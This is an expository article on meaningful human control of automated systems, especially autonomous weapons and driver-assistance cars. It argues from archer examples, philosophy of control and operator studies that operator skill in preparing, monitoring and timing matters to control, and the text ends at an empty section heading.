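# Operator expertise and meaningful human control of automated systems

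## Human control, automation and the skilled operator

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether a person really governs what an automated system does. An automated system is a machine that carries out part of a task without a person directing each step, such as an autopilot, a car that keeps its distance from the car in front, or a gun that tracks incoming rockets. The operator is the person who sets the system up, supervises it or can stop it while it is in use. The earliest definition covered what the operator should know and do, but not how skilled the operator must be.

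In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2021) compares two archers. The expert sets up the shot, senses the wind changing and fires during a lull. The novice may want the bullseye just as much but cannot guide the arrow to it, and fires without considering the wind or their own state. Devitt concludes that only the expert has meaningful control of the shot, though a philosopher might answer that the novice controls the shot but shoots badly. Devitt also argues that delay matters, because the longer an arrow is in the air, the more can happen to it that nobody decided.

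Someone who supervises a machine differs from both archers because the machine carries out the shot. It may find the target, track it and correct the flight. The supervisor still chooses what the machine aims at, monitors its progress, and decides when to release it or call it off. If a novice archer lacks control of an arrow for want of skill, does a supervisor who is unskilled at these remaining tasks also lack control of the machine?

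### Where the standard came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from April 2013, when it was used in a dispute about British policy. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as a small technical step, and lawful if the system properly applied the rules of war. Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, pointed out in *Killer Robots* (2013) that the minister's promise ruled out little, because a human would set some of the mission's parameters even for a fully autonomous weapon. The group used the word "meaningful" to demand more control than that.

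The paper named three requirements for meaningful human control and said there might be others. The first, *information*, is that the operator and the planners know the target area, why a particular object became a target, the purpose of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects there. The second, *action*, is that a human operator takes a positive step to start the attack. The third, *accountability*, is that the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack answer for the result. All three apply to individual attacks, so control is no longer meaningful if one approval starts a series of attacks that each needed a separate assessment of the target and its surroundings. People soon began using the phrase "meaningful human control" without this limit. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the United Nations Institute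 for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted that people were using the phrase without saying whether they meant control of a weapon system, of some of its functions or of a single attack.

Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, objects to each requirement. She argues that the law of armed conflict already obliges commanders to gather information, that requiring a human to start every attack gives up the speed for which armies want autonomous weapons, and that accountability comes after the event and so has no effect on what the system does. A state might decide to accept the loss of speed. The objection to accountability is harder to answer, because a person can be accountable for an outcome they had no means of changing.

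Another gap is that "adequate information" covers what the operator receives, but not whether the operator can use it. Devitt's novice archer could therefore meet all three requirements. The novice can be fully briefed on the target and the wind, release the string deliberately, and take the blame for a miss.

Later versions partly closed this gap. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, compared the campaigners' statements with the way armed forces already use weapons. They kept the requirements for an informed, conscious decision and enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. They added that makers must design and test the weapon, and operators must be properly trained, so that control is effective. A restatement by Article 36 (2016) called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology and for *timely* human judgement and action,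 with the potential for timely intervention. The requirements for training and timeliness are close to a requirement for skill, but they do not mention it explicitly.

There is no agreed definition of meaningful human control, but the proposed definitions share the idea that a person must have enough control for the outcome to reflect their informed decision, not merely their presence.

### In, on and out of the loop

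An older vocabulary classifies systems by the human's place in "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A 1965 review written for NASA divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out three labels for weapons. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human *out of* the loop, it needs no human input.

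The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the labels to official American categories. A semi-autonomous weapon (in the loop) engages only targets that an operator has selected. Operators of a supervised weapon (on the loop) can monitor and halt an engagement. A weapon with the human out of the loop, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention. Any weapon that itself identifies, selects and engages targets after activation is an autonomous weapon system, whether or not an operator supervises it.

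These terms all describe a position, and even the position can be hard to determine. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues for dropping the terms, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which manages a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, including steering and deciding when to switch the system on and off, but on the loop if it is only the control of speed and distance.

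A bigger problem is that the labels set no minimum for what the person can do. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo for diplomats in Geneva, describes someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person still counts as in the loop. Human Rights Watch had the same problem with its own scheme, and counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the weapon was effectively out of the loop.

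The US Army's C-RAM guns detect, track and shoot down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. An operator certifies the target, typically with very little time before the gun fires. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who said that the human "just presses the button" to authorise the weapon, near the limit of how fast people can react. Horowitz and Scharre point out that people exercise control over defensive systems of this general type by setting the rules of engagement, deciding when to activate the system, and supervising it so that they can turn it off when the circumstances no longer suit it. On this view, people do control the gun, but mostly through what they do before the operator presses the button.

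*Autonomous weapons* (2018), Merel Ekelhof's post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a night of cloud and heavy rain. Other people have already chosen and approved the target. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach it, waits for the computer to suggest the moment of release, and presses a switch, probably without ever seeing the compound. Most people would readily say this pilot is in the loop, yet the pilot makes the same hand movement as the person with the light and the button. The difference lies in what the pilot knows about the weapon, the target and the circumstances, and whether the pilot can use that knowledge.

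Ekelhof concludes instead that control in an armed force is spread over many people, and that looking only at the person who releases the weapon misses most of it. The warning is fair, because even a highly skilled pilot cannot make up for a planner who approved the wrong building. An assessment of an operator therefore has to begin with which decisions belong to the operator.

### Three tasks

Operators commonly make three kinds of decision. *Preparing* means deciding the system's target, limits, settings and stopping conditions before it is released. *Monitoring* means noticing and understanding changes in the system and its surroundings while it runs. *Timing* means choosing when to start, hold, intervene or abort. Timing matters because an operator's action can change the outcome only during a certain period, called the intervention window.

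The division has a precedent in engineering. Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people supervise machines, listed five steps, which Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) reproduce in *Human control of AI systems*: planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the experience. Planning and teaching are parts of preparing. Intervening is part of timing, which also includes choosing when to begin. Learning happens between uses and is one way an operator gets better at the other steps. Devitt's expert archer does all three tasks in a few seconds by setting up the shot, sensing the wind and waiting for the lull.

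A partly automated car steers and manages its own speed. The driver does the rest of the driving, including watching the road and detecting hazards, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*. To prepare, the driver decides whether the system suits the road and weather, sets the speed and following distance, and learns what the car may fail to handle. The driver then monitors both the traffic and the car's behaviour, and judges when to brake or take the wheel.

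An invented example shows how the tasks affect one another. A car is travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, when a stationary vehicle comes into view 150 metres ahead. Braking at a steady 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 67 metres to stop (its speed squared divided by twice the braking rate). That leaves 83 metres, which the car covers in 2.7 seconds. If the driver stays in the lane, those 2.7 seconds are the intervention window for avoiding a collision. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to apply the brakes after noticing the vehicle will stop in time if they notice it at once, but not if they notice it two seconds late. Had the driver set the speed to 90 km/h, the window would have been 4.2 seconds, long enough to stop in either case.

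The NTSB (2026), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes in 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Fords running the company's hands-free system, BlueCruise, drove into stationary vehicles. It concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both. In Philadelphia, the car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles moments before the impact, a cue to the hazard for anyone monitoring the road. The NTSB found no record of braking or steering by the driver or the system before the Ford hit, and two people died. Both drivers were on the loop and could have overridden the car. However, the finding concerns reliance and does not measure skill, so both drivers may have been capable of an emergency stop had they been watching.

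### What counts as expertise

Expertise here means skill shown by reliably good performance at a task. "Reliably" excludes luck, such as a gust that carries a poor shot into the bullseye. Devitt classes this skill as "knowing how", which philosophers distinguish from "knowing that". A driver can know *that* the car might fail to stop for a stationary vehicle without knowing *how* to watch for one during an hour on an empty motorway.

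Skill is distinct from the instruction, practice and experience through which people acquire it, though they are easily confused. A certificate of attendance shows only that an organisation trained the operator. The value of experience depends on what the operator did during that time. Thousands of uneventful hours with a machine that works well offer little practice in taking over from it. Tsamados and colleagues add that the longer a system performs well, the more its operator is likely to trust it, which can mean checking it less.

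Authority is permission to decide. A commander can grant or withdraw it without changing the operator's ability. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph on autonomous weapons, lists certification and authority as separate pillars, alongside restriction and accountability.

Confidence is an operator's own estimate of their skill, and it can be badly wrong. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten sailors died in the collision. Steering had passed by accident from one bridge station to another. The crew were at the controls and had the authority to use them, but they were confused about who had the steering and could not regain control of the ship in time. As DiNapoli recounts, Navy investigators found that the watchstanders had too little proficiency with their systems and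 knowledge of them, and blamed complacency and over-confidence, among other things.

Federal investigators found that the design of the ship's fairly new touch-screen steering system was also a cause, because it had made such errors by the crew more likely. A later Navy inquiry acknowledged a tendency to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained and proficient on the older equipment. A person's expertise is specific to a particular task and particular equipment, so a change of equipment can quickly turn an expert into a novice.

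## Why skill might be a condition of control

Devitt needs only a few sentences to conclude that the expert archer has meaningful control and the novice does not. With the unstated steps filled in, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Control of an action covers its whole course, from the decision to the consequences in the world.
2. A person controls that course only if they can guide it to the result they intend. Wanting the result is not enough.
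3. The result depends on conditions that vary, such as the wind and the archer's own state. Guiding the arrow therefore includes taking account of those conditions and choosing when to shoot.
4. The ability to do this reliably is a skill.
5. The novice does not have this skill.

It follows that the novice does not have meaningful control of the shot.

The premise most open to dispute is that control requires the ability to guide the arrow to the intended result. The novice controls whether to shoot, when to let go, and the rough direction of the arrow, but not where it lands. Someone who says the novice controls the shot but shoots badly probably means the release, whereas Devitt means the landing. Since meaningful human control is supposed to make the outcome reflect a person's decision, Devitt's reading fits that purpose better.

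Not everyone uses the word "control" as Devitt does, so some of the disagreement is about words. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator who reflexively pressed a button to approve strikes might have meaningful control over every aspect of the weapon yet exercise little judgement. It used "control" to mean the power to affect the machine, and "judgement" to mean the skilled part.

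Devitt says that the novice archer "is not in meaningful control", but in the next sentence says that the novice "lacks full control". The second claim is much weaker, since even an expert lacks full control of an arrow in the wind. The novice also has two separate faults, poor aim and rash timing, and an archer can have either one without the other.

### Success because of skill

The archer is a favourite example of the philosopher Ernest Sosa, whose work Devitt uses later in the same chapter. Sosa holds that knowledge is a kind of success that people owe to their own competence, and he explains this by comparing beliefs to shots at a target. A shot is *accurate* if it hits, *adroit* if it is skilful, and *apt* if it hits because it was skilful.

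A shot can hit its target (be accurate) and be skilful (adroit) without being apt, which requires that it hit because of the archer's skill. Greco's review of Sosa's 2021 book *Epistemic Explanations* describes a skilful shot that one gust blows off course and another blows back, so that it hits by luck.

Aptness is close to what Devitt wants from control, because it ties the outcome to the person. However, Sosa is writing about how good an attempt is and who deserves credit for its success. Applying his account to control requires a further premise, that an outcome reflects a person's decision only when the person's competence explains it. This is plausible for an archer with an ordinary bow, but less obvious when a machine does the aiming, because the competence behind a hit may then belong mostly to the engineers.

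Sosa also divides competence into skill, shape and situation. In Greco's example, a good driver has the skill even when asleep. To be in the right shape, the driver must also be awake and sober. The right situation includes a sound road and good weather. A test of skill taken on a clear morning may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same operator will perform at the end of a night shift.

The choice of shot is the part of Sosa's account that matters most for supervisors. Sosa told Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists. Interview with Ernest Sosa*, that a competition archer has almost no choice of shot and must shoot when their turn comes, whatever the light and however tired they are, whereas a hunter can choose. Sosa imagines a huntress, Diana, who takes a wild long shot in the dark while drunk and hits through sheer dexterity. The shot is apt but badly chosen. For a shot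 to be *fully apt*, she must also competently judge the risk of missing, and sometimes the right decision is not to shoot.

Devitt's expert, who waits for a lull, behaves like the hunter. So does the supervisor of an automated system, who may do none of the shooting and still have to decide whether and when it should happen. If choosing the shot is a skill separate from aiming, supervisors can be good or bad at it even when the machine's aim is perfect.

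Being good at choosing takes more than caution. An archer who shot only at targets a foot away would almost never miss, but Sosa calls this an unimpressive competence. A competent archer must also take the shots that would succeed.

### The two archers in numbers

To separate aim from timing, suppose that lulls in the wind fill 40% of the time and gusts the other 60%. A strong archer hits the target with 90% of shots in a lull and 30% in a gust. A novice hits with 20% in a lull and 5% in a gust.

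If the strong archer shoots at random moments, the hit rate is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 30% = 54%. For the novice, it is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. If they shoot only during lulls and never misjudge one, the strong archer hits 90% of the time and the novice 20%.

Real archers misread the wind. Suppose one recognises 80% of lulls but mistakes 20% of gusts for lulls. Out of 100 moments, 40 are lulls, and the archer recognises 32 of them. The other 60 are gusts, and the archer mistakes 12 of them for lulls. The archer is therefore willing to shoot in 44 of the 100 moments. The strong archer's hit rate is (32 × 90% + 12 × 30%) ÷ 44, or about 74%.

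| When the archer shoots | Strong archer | Novice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random moments | 54% | 11% |
| In apparent lulls, with the errors above | 74% | 16% |
| Only in real lulls | 90% | 20% |

For an archer, preparing means setting up the shot, monitoring means reading the wind, and timing means choosing when to hold or release the arrow. When both archers release at random times, the strong archer's better preparation alone gives a hit rate 43 percentage points higher than the novice's. Perfect monitoring and timing add only 9 points for the novice but 36 for the strong archer, because good timing helps little when the shot would miss anyway.

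In this example, monitoring and timing help only when combined. An archer who reads the wind perfectly but must shoot on command stays at the random rate, as does one who waits for lulls but cannot tell them from gusts. With the errors above, the strong archer gains about 20 of the possible 36 points and misses out on the other 16 by misreading the wind.

The same figures illustrate Sosa's point about excessive caution. Suppose the strong archer becomes more cautious, recognising only half of the lulls but mistaking only 5% of gusts for lulls. The hit rate rises to about 82%, but the archer is willing to shoot at only 23 moments in 100 instead of 44. Whether that is an improvement depends on how long the archer can wait.

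### Guidance control

Devitt also appeals to *guidance control*, an idea from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think a person needs this kind of control to be morally responsible for an action. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, introduces it with two car journeys. In one, a driver steers right and could have steered left. In the other, the driver steers right in exactly the same way, but a hidden fault in the steering would have sent the car right whatever the driver did. Fischer holds that both drivers guide the car and so have guidance control. Only the driver with working steering also has *regulative control*, the power to make the car go somewhere else.

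Guidance control requires that a person's way of deciding responds to reasons and is their own. It responds to reasons if the person can recognise good reasons, including moral ones, and choose accordingly. Fischer tests this by keeping the way of deciding fixed and asking what the person would do in other situations where there was good reason to act differently. A person makes the way of deciding their own by taking responsibility for acting from it, which rules out decisions produced by hypnosis or secret manipulation of the brain.

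Neither part of guidance control requires skill with a bow. If the novice would have noticed a child running in front of the target and lowered the bow, the novice's decision to shoot responds to reasons. Even a rash novice probably meets this condition, because people who don't stop to think are often able to do so. Guidance control therefore supports Devitt's argument less than one might expect.

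One way skill might be a condition of control is that recognising a reason can take training. Someone new to a radar screen might see a dot change direction and not realise that the aircraft is turning away, which is a reason to hold fire. They are willing to respond to reasons but lack the monitoring skill to recognise this one.

Fischer's faulty car also shows why a standard for moral responsibility may be the wrong standard for appointing an operator. Suppose a machine's stop button is disconnected without the supervisor's knowledge, but the machine happens to do exactly what the supervisor wanted. On Fischer's account, the supervisor could still be responsible for that run. But conditions may change in later runs, so anyone appointing a supervisor needs a working stop button and a person who knows when to press it.

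### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extend Fischer and Ravizza's idea from individual people to people who act through machines. They treat the machine as part of the means by which people decide and act, and propose two conditions that the combined system of people and machine must meet.

The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. "Respond" has a strict meaning here, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A system that correctly reports children near a target must also be one that would not have reported them had they been absent, and it must adjust its behaviour when the facts change what people have reason to do.

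Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did so very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Its success depended on the background, as the lucky archer's hit depended on the wind.

The *tracing condition* requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person among those who design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

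Neither condition requires this person to be the operator. A system can meet the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of designers, lawmakers or commanders. Engineers can also meet it by changing the system's surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it runs in a lane cyclists cannot enter. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in the machine's performance. Indirect control could provide much of what the tracking condition requires.

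But the operator is also part of the system that has to respond. If a car's designers rely on the driver to notice stationary vehicles, and the driver cannot do so in time, the car and driver together fail to respond to a relevant fact. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that designers of assisted cruise control need to find out whether drivers are able and motivated in practice to do their part. They also argue that a person whose actions make a real difference may still lack meaningful control if they cannot respond appropriately in the circumstances or do not understand what the machine can do.

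The tracing condition requires at least one person to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. In one example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have too little training or experience with it. Nobody meets both requirements, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control even though everyone means well. Training the commanders better would meet the condition, as would having the programmers take responsibility for how the weapon is used. In either case, the operator could be a beginner.

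One objection to the tracking condition would make the tracing condition even more important. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, describe a critic's argument that tracking cannot settle who is responsible. If the reasons a system responds to are facts, such as the presence of a child, they are the same for everybody, so the system's response does not single out any particular person. The critic concludes that tracing alone should identify who is in control. Tracking would still be useful as a test of whether the system behaves properly.

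On these accounts, operators need skill at whatever tasks other people and the machine leave to them. Devitt's archer has to do everything, but an arrow that steers itself would leave the archer less to do, and a team can divide the work so that no member needs every skill. Devitt's premise about guiding the outcome still holds, but the ability to guide it may be spread among an operator, other people and a machine.

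### Four hard cases

The novice in the example, shooting at random moments, hits about once in nine shots. Such a hit is accurate but not apt. A test like Nozick's leads to the same conclusion, because if the novice had been aiming at the outer ring, the arrow would have been about as likely to land in the bullseye. Where the arrow lands does not depend on what the novice wanted, so it is not under the novice's control. This case is easy for Devitt's argument.

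An expert archer waits for a real lull in the wind, shoots well, and misses because of a gust nobody could have foreseen. Devitt would blame bad luck, not incompetence. It seems right that the archer still had the ability to control such shots but did not control where this arrow landed. People who choose operators care mainly about that ability, while accident investigators also have to ask whether the operator controlled the particular outcome.

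Much depends on whether the gust was unforeseeable. In the book Greco reviews, Sosa argues that performers may take many background conditions for granted unless something suggests otherwise. A fielder deserves full credit for a catch under floodlights even if, unknown to the fielder, the lights could easily have failed. By the same reasoning, an archer need not worry about every possible gust. But if the flags near the target had already begun to stir, an archer who missed that warning failed to monitor the conditions. An operator whose mistakes can kill should presumably take less for granted than a fielder.

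A skilled operator may have unlawful aims. Sosa told Marshall that a fully apt shot can also be a "horrible murder". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a similar point about control of weapons. In their example, a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They judge that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and the commander is clearly to blame.

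This is hard to reconcile with a tracking condition that refers to relevant *moral* reasons. They reply that people can disagree about whose reasons are relevant, and that meaningful control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. Otherwise, a prosecutor would have to concede that the murderer did not control the weapon, which would be strange. Skill makes operators more likely to achieve their aims, whether or not those aims are moral.

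Suppose a novice archer knows that they cannot aim, shoots towards a target with people standing near it, and hits one of them. The novice did not control where the arrow went, but is plainly to blame for shooting at all. Philosophers explain such cases by tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink, knowing that they would drive.

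The novice archer meets the tracing condition, since they understand the bow, their own limits and that others will blame them, but not the tracking condition, because the arrow's path hardly depends on their reasons. So an operator can be to blame without having control, which is a problem for any organisation that treats a named, accountable person as proof of control.

### Control as a matter of degree

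The archers' hit rates run from 11% to 90%, and no point in that range marks where control begins. Specialists in meaningful human control seem to take a similar view. Verhagen and colleagues held an online discussion of about an hour and a half with five of them, from engineering, law, human factors and computer science. The experts discussed a firefighting robot that would make routine decisions itself and pass morally sensitive ones to a human operator, who could also step in at any time. Two of them said that meaningful human control is a spectrum rather than simply present or absent, and the others seemed to agree. Five people in one conversation is a small sample, though all of them had published on the subject.

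The group also discussed a method for scoring the tracing condition. Assessors rate four things on a six-point scale: how much operational control someone exercises, how involved a human is, how well that person can understand and interact with the robot, and how well they understand their moral responsibility. A low score on an earlier item limits how much the later ones can contribute. The experts generally found the method useful, but they opposed setting a pass mark, partly because the scores are subjective, and preferred to aim for the highest possible score.

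That advice is reasonable for a designer, but it is less help to someone deciding whether a particular operator may take charge of a particular machine, because that decision is yes or no. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that judging whether a system responds reliably enough may require a threshold, which depends on the purpose. For example, a 74% hit rate might be excellent in a sport but unacceptable in a weapon.

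The experts were also wary of judging control by results. One pointed out that a single outcome, good or bad, does not always show whether control was present, although enough outcomes together give a very good overall picture. For example, suppose an assessor knows that one of the invented archers is shooting at random moments, and that it is equally likely to be the strong one or the novice. One hit raises the chance that it is the strong archer from 50% to 83%, while one miss lowers it to 34%. Three hits in a row raise it to over 99%. A real assessor would need far more evidence, because real operators do not come in two known types and conditions change between trials.

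Some outcomes are also more informative than others. In the firefighting example, the operator can fail to step in when the robot makes a moral decision it should have left to the operator, or can step in needlessly. Two of the experts thought the failures to step in mattered for meaningful control and the needless interventions mostly did not. That may be true of a robot that has time to wait, but needless caution can also be a fault, as with Sosa's archer who shoots only from a foot away.

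A clear failure to step in may have causes other than a lack of skill. All five experts took failures caused by overload as a sign that meaningful control was lacking, and one called the problem "operator capacity being lower than their responsibility". They also wanted to know why an operator had been unaware of a moral decision. One argued that if the robot gave the operator no way to notice the decision, the operator should not be held responsible, and the designer might be.

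## Preparing the action

With some automated systems, preparing is the operator's only task, because nobody can intervene after release. The Harpy, a loitering munition, circles for up to two hours looking for a radar whose signature its operator has specified, then attacks it without further human action. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) argue that the operator can still be in control if they correctly foresaw the situations the weapon would meet. They call this ability *anticipatory awareness*. Unlike situation awareness, which covers only the present and the near future, it includes scenarios of which there is no sign yet.

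People rely on control in advance when the enemy may jam the radio link, when a signal would give away the machine's position, or when events move too fast. Boardman and McNeish add in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that there may be too many machines to supervise, or too much information for a person to follow. In all these cases, the accuracy of the operator's forecast limits how well they can control the machine.

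### From the surroundings to the stopping rule

In a gentler example from van Diggelen and colleagues, a drone photographs a village from low altitude. Someone at a base gives it a route that avoids the sacred buildings, and it flies the route unsupervised.

The operator first decides whether the drone suits the village that day. A novice can look up the maximum wind speed in the manual. An expert also knows how gusts between buildings affect the drone, and that the streets will be crowded on a market day. The Harpy's designers did not intend it for cities, where too much is unpredictable. Reading the conditions also takes skill, and a pilot who misreads the weather may not find out until flying into it. In *Interpretability of Aviation Weather Information Displays for General Aviation*, pilots answered questions about official American weather displays, similar to those they would face when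 planning a flight. Their average score was 59%, and student pilots did worse than experienced ones on displays of current conditions.

Next, the operator defines the target. The operator has a particular object in mind, but the machine receives only a description, such as a radar signature or a set of coordinates. An expert asks what else would fit that description. For instance, a radar beside a hospital could have the same signature as one in an empty field. The problem is worse in *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about fictional drones that use a photograph of a person's face to hunt them. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that the operator would need to know how the drones treat lookalikes, half-hidden faces and targets surrounded by bystanders, and they doubt that anyone could. Because the machine strikes exactly what the operator described, a bad description may go unnoticed until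 somebody inspects the site.

Whatever the law requires, limits on area, duration and number of actions reduce how much the operator has to foresee. The Harpy's time limit has this purpose. In an invented example, events that require a change of plan happen on average once every 50 hours in each square kilometre of the village. A drone that covers 4 square kilometres for 2 hours will meet 4 × 2 ÷ 50 = 0.16 of them on average. If the events are independent, the chance of meeting at least one is 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15%. Halving both the area and the time cuts this to about 4%. Limiting the number of actions has a similar effect. If each action has an independent 2% chance of being a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 18% for ten actions and 6% for three.

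The arithmetic is easy, but the rate has to come from someone who knows the village and which days are busier. If the limits are too tight, the drone will return before it has photographed anything useful. Limits that are too loose are likely to cause trouble late in the flight, when conditions in the village have had the most time to diverge from the forecast.

The operator also has to learn how the system tends to fail. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a hypothetical ground vehicle whose sensor reports, with 95% confidence, that there is an enemy truck ahead. The figure measures how well the image fits the machine's model, which may differ from the chance that a truck is there. In ordinary light, with scenes like those in the training data, a commander could reasonably rely on it. In fog, the machine might identify every vehicle as a truck. If it does, and only one vehicle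 in five on that road is a truck, its reports will be right 20% of the time, whatever confidence it displays. A novice who doesn't know this has no reason to doubt the 95% figure, and may discover the error only after attacking the wrong vehicle.

This knowledge does not have to be technical. People use satellite navigation successfully without understanding its algorithms, because they know roughly how it behaves. But Devitt concedes that it can be very hard to predict when a system will become untrustworthy. Boardman and McNeish also warn that several systems working together may behave in ways nobody anticipated, so that people lose control of the combined system.

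Finally, the operator decides which conditions will stop the machine, and its sensors must be able to detect them. "Stop if civilians are present" is useless if the machine cannot identify civilians. Suppose the drone meets a funeral procession and flies on because nobody left instructions for one. Van Diggelen and colleagues would treat this as a failure of anticipatory awareness that could mean a loss of meaningful control. This standard seems demanding because nobody can list every possible event, but a general rule can cover events its author did not imagine. An expert who had never thought of funerals might have set the drone to turn back if it detected more than 20 people outdoors, though that rule would also cause some needless returns.

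### How experts and novices plan

The most detailed comparison comes from *Decision-Making in a Dynamic Environment* (Kobus, Proctor and colleagues, 2000), which tested 52 US Marines on a laptop simulation of a command post. Each played a battalion commander preparing for a night assault across a river. Incoming reconnaissance reports showed the enemy in a place that friendly forces were supposed to hold. The Marines had to choose the key location on the map, changing their choice as often as they liked, and then write orders. About half began with old intelligence and the others with more recent reports.

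The researchers split the Marines into 29 who had spent 90 days or less in command posts and 23 who had spent between 91 days and ten years there. They counted the time until a Marine's last choice of key location as assessing the situation, and the time from then until the Marine began writing orders as choosing a plan.

| | More experienced | Less experienced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing the situation | 12.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
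| Choosing a plan | 3.1 minutes | 6.8 minutes |
| From assessment to finished orders, starting with old intelligence | 8.4 minutes | 17.7 minutes |
| Plan agreed with the textbook solution | 87% | 48% |

The two groups did not differ significantly in how soon they began writing orders. The experienced Marines spent more of that time working out what was happening, then less time deciding what to do. When they had more recent intelligence, the groups took almost the same time to get from assessment to finished orders. They were about equally confident in their plans, although the less experienced Marines were wrong much more often. An assessor therefore could not have identified the better planners by their speed or confidence.

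The study measured experience rather than skill, and just 91 days was enough to count as "more experienced". The scenario and its solution came from a published book of tactical exercises, which some of the experienced Marines could have read.

Pilots also seem to change how they gather information as they become experts. Wiggins, Stevens and colleagues (2002), in *Expert, intermediate and novice performance during simulated pre-flight decision-making*, gave pilots three planning problems with time limits of two to seven minutes and recorded which information they consulted and in what order. The experts took a qualitatively different approach from both the novices and the intermediate pilots. Wiggins and O'Hare, in *Expertise in Aeronautical Weather-Related Decision Making*, also found that experienced and less experienced pilots searched for information differently in six simulated flights.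 If intermediate pilots plan like novices, a moderate number of flying hours may be weak evidence that someone can prepare a flight well.

Experts don't always plan for longer than novices. *Accuracy of Dental Implant Placement* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared ten dentists who had each done more than 100 implant operations with ten who had done fewer than ten. Each dentist planned the position of an implant on a computer, then drilled into a plastic jaw through a template that guided the drill to the planned position. They did this once with each of two makes of template. The experts spent twice as long planning on the computer with one make, 7.6 minutes against 3.8, but planning times did not differ significantly with the other.

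Experience also made no significant difference to how closely the implants matched the plan. With only ten dentists in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, but the beginners' implants were slightly closer on average. Song and colleagues measured the distance from the planned position and did not judge whether that position was a good one. A template can help a beginner place an implant exactly in a badly planned position. As a machine carries out instructions more accurately, the result depends more on whoever wrote the instructions.

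Gathering more information doesn't prove that someone is planning better. According to *Distal Radius Fracture Management*, more experienced surgeons were more likely to order a CT scan when planning treatment for a broken wrist, and more likely to operate. The paper suggests that they may have known more about which treatments work, but may also have been more exposed to marketing by medical companies.

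### What the F-16 pilot could decide

In the F-16 mission that Merel Ekelhof describes for the ICRC, as in the dentists' task, the equipment carries out the plan accurately, but other people made the pilot's plan. The aircraft carries JDAMs, bombs that use GPS to steer themselves to given coordinates. Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package, which typically includes a description of the military compound, its coordinates, the point to hit, the recommended weapons and a weather forecast. The package also estimates the risk to civilians, which in this case is low, provided the attackers take the precautions that the planners have chosen.

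Armed forces divide such a mission into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This pilot exercises less judgement in these steps than their names suggest. The pilot finds the target by flying to programmed coordinates. Fixing it normally means identifying it with sensors, but because of the cloud and rain the pilot relies on the approval that others gave before take-off. The target is a compound, which does not move, so there is little to track.

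In the target step, intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already considered the law and the risk to civilians, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the bomb's course, angle and speed at impact. To engage, the pilot presses the release switch when the computer suggests it. The assessment may be only a report that the bomb hit, which other people then have to supplement.

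The planners had therefore settled the target, the weapon, the aim point and the precautions. The pilot still had some discretion, because commanders may allow a strike without further approval when the risk to civilians is low. A skilled pilot could presumably also notice a mistyped coordinate or a navigation fault, or call off the attack if one of the precautions became impossible.

### Control by an organisation

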